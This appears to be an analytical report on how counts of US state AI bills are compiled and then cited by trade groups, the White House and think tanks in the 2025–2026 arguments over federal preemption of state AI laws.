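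NCSL's 2026 total of 1,539 bills is 49% higher than its October 2025 total of 1,033, but the true increase may be smaller. The 2025 count was made before the year ended, and the 2026 total may include bills carried over from 2025.

MultiState and IAPP appear not to have published comparable totals for 2026. The IAPP article by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan cites outside estimates of at least 240 new bills by February 1, in addition to those held over from 2025. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group, released its annual review of state AI bills on December 1. Its announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), gives no total but reports that nearly every state in session introduced such legislation.

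The number of AI laws does not seem to have grown along with the number of bills. Babwah Brennen counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 in 39 states a year earlier. His count is lower than NCSL's 280 partly because of its date, since California usually acts in the fall. But if his count grows over the rest of 2026 as it did in 2025, it will reach only about 143 (109 × 159 ÷ 121), about half of NCSL's figure. NCSL must be including many laws that NYU's center does not count as AI laws.

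The trackers agree much more closely on chatbots, the busiest topic of 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* lists nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills, Engine counts close to 100 with at least a dozen enacted, and Babwah Brennen counts more than 100 on companion chatbots with 14 enacted. Trackers have less room to differ here because a bill about chatbots is easier to identify than one "related to AI." Engine does not give a source for its number, so some of the agreement could also come from shared data.

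## How the counts are used in lobbying and in arguments over federal preemption

BSA published its first count in 2023 while urging states to pass AI laws. Two years later, business groups were citing a different, larger total to persuade Congress to block such laws through federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Part of the dispute over preemption is about what can be concluded from a large number of bills.

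### What BSA asked for

When BSA released its count of 191 bills in September 2023, Craig Albright compared AI with privacy, where many national business groups had pressed unsuccessfully for a federal law while the states passed their own. On AI, BSA would lobby at both the state and federal levels. "We're calling on [state] legislators to pass bills, we'll work with them," Albright told reporters (Mitchell, 2023, *BSA Announces 440% Increase in State AI Legislation in 2023*).

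BSA's 2024 agenda, shared with Axios, asked Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. An impact assessment is a written review of what a system does, whom it could harm and how the company has reduced the risk. BSA wanted state bills to include the same requirement, with separate duties for developers and deployers. The distinction matters to BSA's members because a software company can test a hiring tool before selling it but often can't see how each employer uses the results.

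In May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a moratorium on state AI laws into that year's budget bill. Its main clause would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, 2025), a joint letter from state legislators and the AI researcher Gary Marcus, quotes the clause. By late June, the proposal had become a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

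BSA (2025) responded on June 26 with a statement from Albright that sympathized with the pause's aim but neither opposed the pause nor asked Congress to pass it. Readers could easily mistake the statement for an endorsement. Albright described the pause as aimed at a "worst-case scenario," in which state laws clash with one another and companies cannot realistically follow them. The phrase "worst-case" suggests that states had not yet produced such conflicts. He said BSA supports "clear and consistent national standards," which a pause would not have created.

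After the moratorium failed, BSA's senior vice president for global policy, Aaron Cooper, warned that a "patchwork of 50 different state laws" would make it harder for businesses to adopt AI. *BSA SVP Global Policy Aaron Cooper Calls for Federal AI Framework* (Hilu, 2025) also quotes him as wanting "a good framework at the federal level."

In January 2026, BSA proposed a more specific rule called "Preempt With Precision." Under this rule, when Congress sets a national approach to a particular AI issue, the federal law should override state laws on that issue only. Albright's example was the safety of frontier models, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already covered. Congress would require developers of models that pose certain serious risks to write a safety framework and disclose information about it, much as those two states do. States could then no longer set their own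 rules on frontier safety, but they could still legislate on fraud, consumer protection or the workplace. Albright thought frontier safety suited federal law because the state acts deal with national security matters, such as the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

The rule depends on how Congress defines an issue. A state law on how chatbots respond to suicidal users could fall under consumer protection, or under model safety if Congress defined that broadly. BSA also did not say the federal law must be as strict as the laws it replaces. Albright suggested Congress could set voluntary disclosure standards and exempt companies that follow them from state transparency requirements.

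BSA cited no bill count in the June statement or the January post. Its rule depends on how many states regulate the issue Congress is taking up, so a count of all AI bills would be of little use. In January 2026, Albright named two states that regulate frontier safety.

### How the totals spread

Both sides of the moratorium debate used BSA's figure for 2024. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (May 2025) cites "nearly 700" bills without naming BSA in the text. The number is almost certainly BSA's, since MultiState had counted 635. Brookings used it to show that states were acting on harms to consumers that Congress had not addressed, though it accepted that the result might be "a patchwork of uneven mandates."

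*Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025), an article for businesses by the law firm Goodwin, gives the same "nearly 700" and adds that "about 20%" became law. That percentage repeats the rounding in BSA's press release, but BSA's own figures give 16.3%. The article also says the moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 "AI regulatory bills" introduced in 2025. "Regulatory" is wrong, because a total that large includes almost any bill that touches on AI.

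By then, the 1,000 figure had largely replaced BSA's. In *1,000 AI Bills*, an essay published in the legal publication Lawfare on May 9, 2025, Frazier and Thierer (2025) put the pace at almost eight new bills a day and urged Congress to preempt or pause state laws. A month later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and a coalition of other business associations wrote to Senate leaders that they "strongly support" the moratorium. They warned that the "more than 1,000" bills already introduced would lead to a growing patchwork. The letter has footnotes for its economic forecast and small-business surveys but none for the number of bills.

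The figure probably did not come from BSA, which has no known total for 2025, but it was about right as a wide count.

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also uses the figure, stating that the "over 1,000 different AI bills" before state legislatures were creating a patchwork of rules. But introducing a bill creates no rules, and the bills were not all different, since broad counts include companion bills.

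The number kept rising in 2026. Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 bills when he complained of "fifty states going in fifty different directions." By June, Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) was referring to more than 1,500 bills.

### From many bills to a federal override

The totals are used to argue that Congress should override state AI laws. The argument is that states are introducing many AI bills and so will pass many AI laws, that these laws will place differing duties on companies, and that the duties will conflict.

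Frazier and Thierer concede that not every bill will pass. Winters and Weiland, writing for the Consumer Federation of America, say that very few became law in 2025. They count 219 of 1,065, or about a fifth, which is a small share but a large number of laws. MultiState counts fewer laws, but its total still rose from 99 in 2024 to 144 in 2025. The number of laws therefore increased along with the number of bills, but the headline figure of 1,000 bills is about five to seven times the number of laws counted for 2025 (1,000 ÷ 219 = 4.6; 1,000 ÷ 144 = 6.9).

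Winters and Weiland also point out that 1,000 bills is only about 0.4% of the nearly 250,000 that states introduced in the previous legislative year. This is a weak objection, because complying with an AI law is no easier for a company when the same legislature also considered hundreds of bills on roads and schools. The percentage does put the raw number in proportion for readers who don't know how many bills legislatures handle.

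Most AI bills do not regulate companies, and writers with quite different views on state regulation agree about this. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, went through the bills during the moratorium debate. Adler (2025), in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*, estimated that:

- about 40% were not really about AI
- about 90% of the rest set no specific requirements for AI developers
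- about 80% of state bills in general never become law

Applying the first two estimates to 1,000 bills leaves about 60 that would bind developers (1,000 × 0.6 × 0.1). If a fifth of those passed, there would be 12 laws. Adler put the number of bills that matter for frontier AI at about 40 a year at most, and said the vast majority of them fail. His estimates are rough. They also concern developers, and an employer or insurer that uses AI would have more bills to worry about.

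Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump administration, was an early critic of state AI bills. In *What's up with the States?*, an August 2025 edition of his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he called the 1,000 figure "factually accurate" but found only "several dozen" bills that were substantively regulatory. He added that this was still a lot of potential regulation. Even Frazier and Thierer approve of some of the bills in their total, such as those to study government use of AI and Montana's law protecting a "right to compute."

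Hayden, in a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, counted enacted laws rather than bills. Of 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025, he found that 33 (12%), from only 12 states, had requirements specific to developers or deployers. That figure may be too low, because MultiState classed 28 laws from 2025 alone as binding on private companies. This would leave only five for 2023 and 2024, when states including Colorado and Utah passed such laws. By either count, the number of binding laws is in the dozens.

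A few dozen laws could still be a serious burden if they conflicted. Frazier and Thierer use New York's RAISE Act as an example, because its draft at the time required a third party to inspect AI developers every year. They argued that if even a handful of states passed similar laws, developers would need different auditors in different states, each using different measures. They also noted that state bills define "artificial intelligence" differently and use vague terms such as "reasonable care," which courts in each state could interpret in their own way. This argument is much better than the one based on 1,000 bills, and it doesn't depend on that count.

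So far, though, the frontier safety laws have converged. According to Hyperdimensional, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed by August 2025 contained no audit requirement. New York then planned amendments to bring it closer to California's law. In 2026, Illinois passed a third such law, which follows the other two on transparency and adds third-party audits from 2028. According to Engine, OpenAI had opposed similar earlier efforts but endorsed the Illinois bill because it saw the bill as "reverse federalism", in which companies follow a standard nationwide once a handful of big states adopt it.

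Chatbot laws are less uniform. Babwah Brennen counts six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control that enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum sees "an increasingly fragmented compliance landscape" emerging from the year's chatbot bills. The think tank has no obvious reason to exaggerate the case for preemption, so its assessment supports the companies' complaint, at least on chatbots.

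Laws can differ, however, without contradicting each other. Texas, for example, requires some websites that can generate sexual material to verify users' ages, while Hayden found no age-verification requirement in California's or New Hampshire's chatbot laws. A company that operates in all three states could comply by checking ages everywhere. It would pay for checks that two of the states don't require, but it wouldn't have to break one state's law to obey another's. Adler asked critics of state laws to identify actual contradictions instead of using the number of bills to imply them. Neither the Chamber's letter nor the White House fact sheet names two laws that a company cannot obey at the same time.

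The U.S. Chamber of Commerce coalition also argued that strict states affect the others. Because companies prefer to sell one national product, it said, they would build to other states' rules and limit what they offer even in states that pass no law. This is plausible, but it partly conflicts with the complaint about fifty sets of rules. A company that builds to the strictest standard has in practice one standard to meet, and its real objection is that California or New York chose it. One law in one large state could cause that problem, even if the other states introduced few bills. In September 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that no single state was close to setting national policy across AI as a whole. Engine's account of the frontier laws suggests that a few states have since done so on that subject.

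Bills can also burden companies before they pass. A company that sells across the country has to read them, estimate which ones might succeed and perhaps lobby for changes, and it may delay a product in the meantime. A wide count is a fair measure of this burden, because someone has to read a bill to learn that it only creates a study group. The burden is heaviest for small firms without legal staff. The coalition's letter cites a 2024 Chamber survey in which 25% of small-business owners said that worries about "legal or compliance issues" had kept them from using AI. Those worries could be about copyright, privacy or existing federal law as well as pending state bills.

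Even if state laws conflict, Congress could respond in several ways. Gonzalez and colleagues accused Frazier and Thierer of offering a false choice between one coherent federal law and a patchwork of state laws. They argued that the real choice was between state laws and almost no law, since Congress had passed little on AI and the moratorium contained no federal rules to replace the state rules it would suspend. Frazier and Thierer had allowed for light federal rules later, but called those details "secondary" to removing the states' powers. They cited earlier pauses as precedents, including a 1998 law that barred states from imposing certain taxes on internet access.

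One option between a full pause and no preemption is to override state law only where a national rule makes most sense. The Carnegie Endowment judged universal preemption "likely unnecessary for now" and thought the case for federal regulation was strongest for the development of AI models, where the government was building its own expertise. Hayden also accepts narrow preemption, but he rejects the administration's claim that state laws form a dangerous patchwork.

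### Preemption since the moratorium

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. The December executive order then tried to restrain the states without new legislation. According to the White House, the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with national policy, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. It also called for a federal framework to preempt state laws, which would require an act of Congress.

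On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the next major attempt at preemption by releasing a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people and companies use the models. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

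The bill was much closer to BSA's proposal than the moratorium was, because it paired preemption with federal duties on a related subject. But model development is a broader subject than frontier safety. According to a document from Trahan's office, the bill would also displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Two objections to the draft did not depend on how many bills states had introduced. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn the existing minimum of state protections into "a federal ceiling." Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would preempt so much state law.

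Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with the FRONTIER Act on July 23. According to a summary from its sponsors, the bill would set uniform national standards on audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

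Trade groups continued to press for one national standard. In the December 2026 announcement of CCIA's annual review, Jones moved directly from the spread of AI bills across the states to concerns about "the new state regulations," much as the White House had a year earlier. CCIA did describe particular measures, including Illinois's audits and proposals to hold developers liable for what users do with their systems. It argued that differing definitions and enforcement standards raise companies' costs. Its state policy director, Megan Stokes, called "a consistent national approach" essential.

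By then, proposals in Congress had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three plans for frontier AI as of December 4: the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the new version.

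None of the three is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. If Congress passed any of them in its current form, states could keep stricter rules for frontier models on top of the federal ones, which BSA's January proposal would have ruled out.
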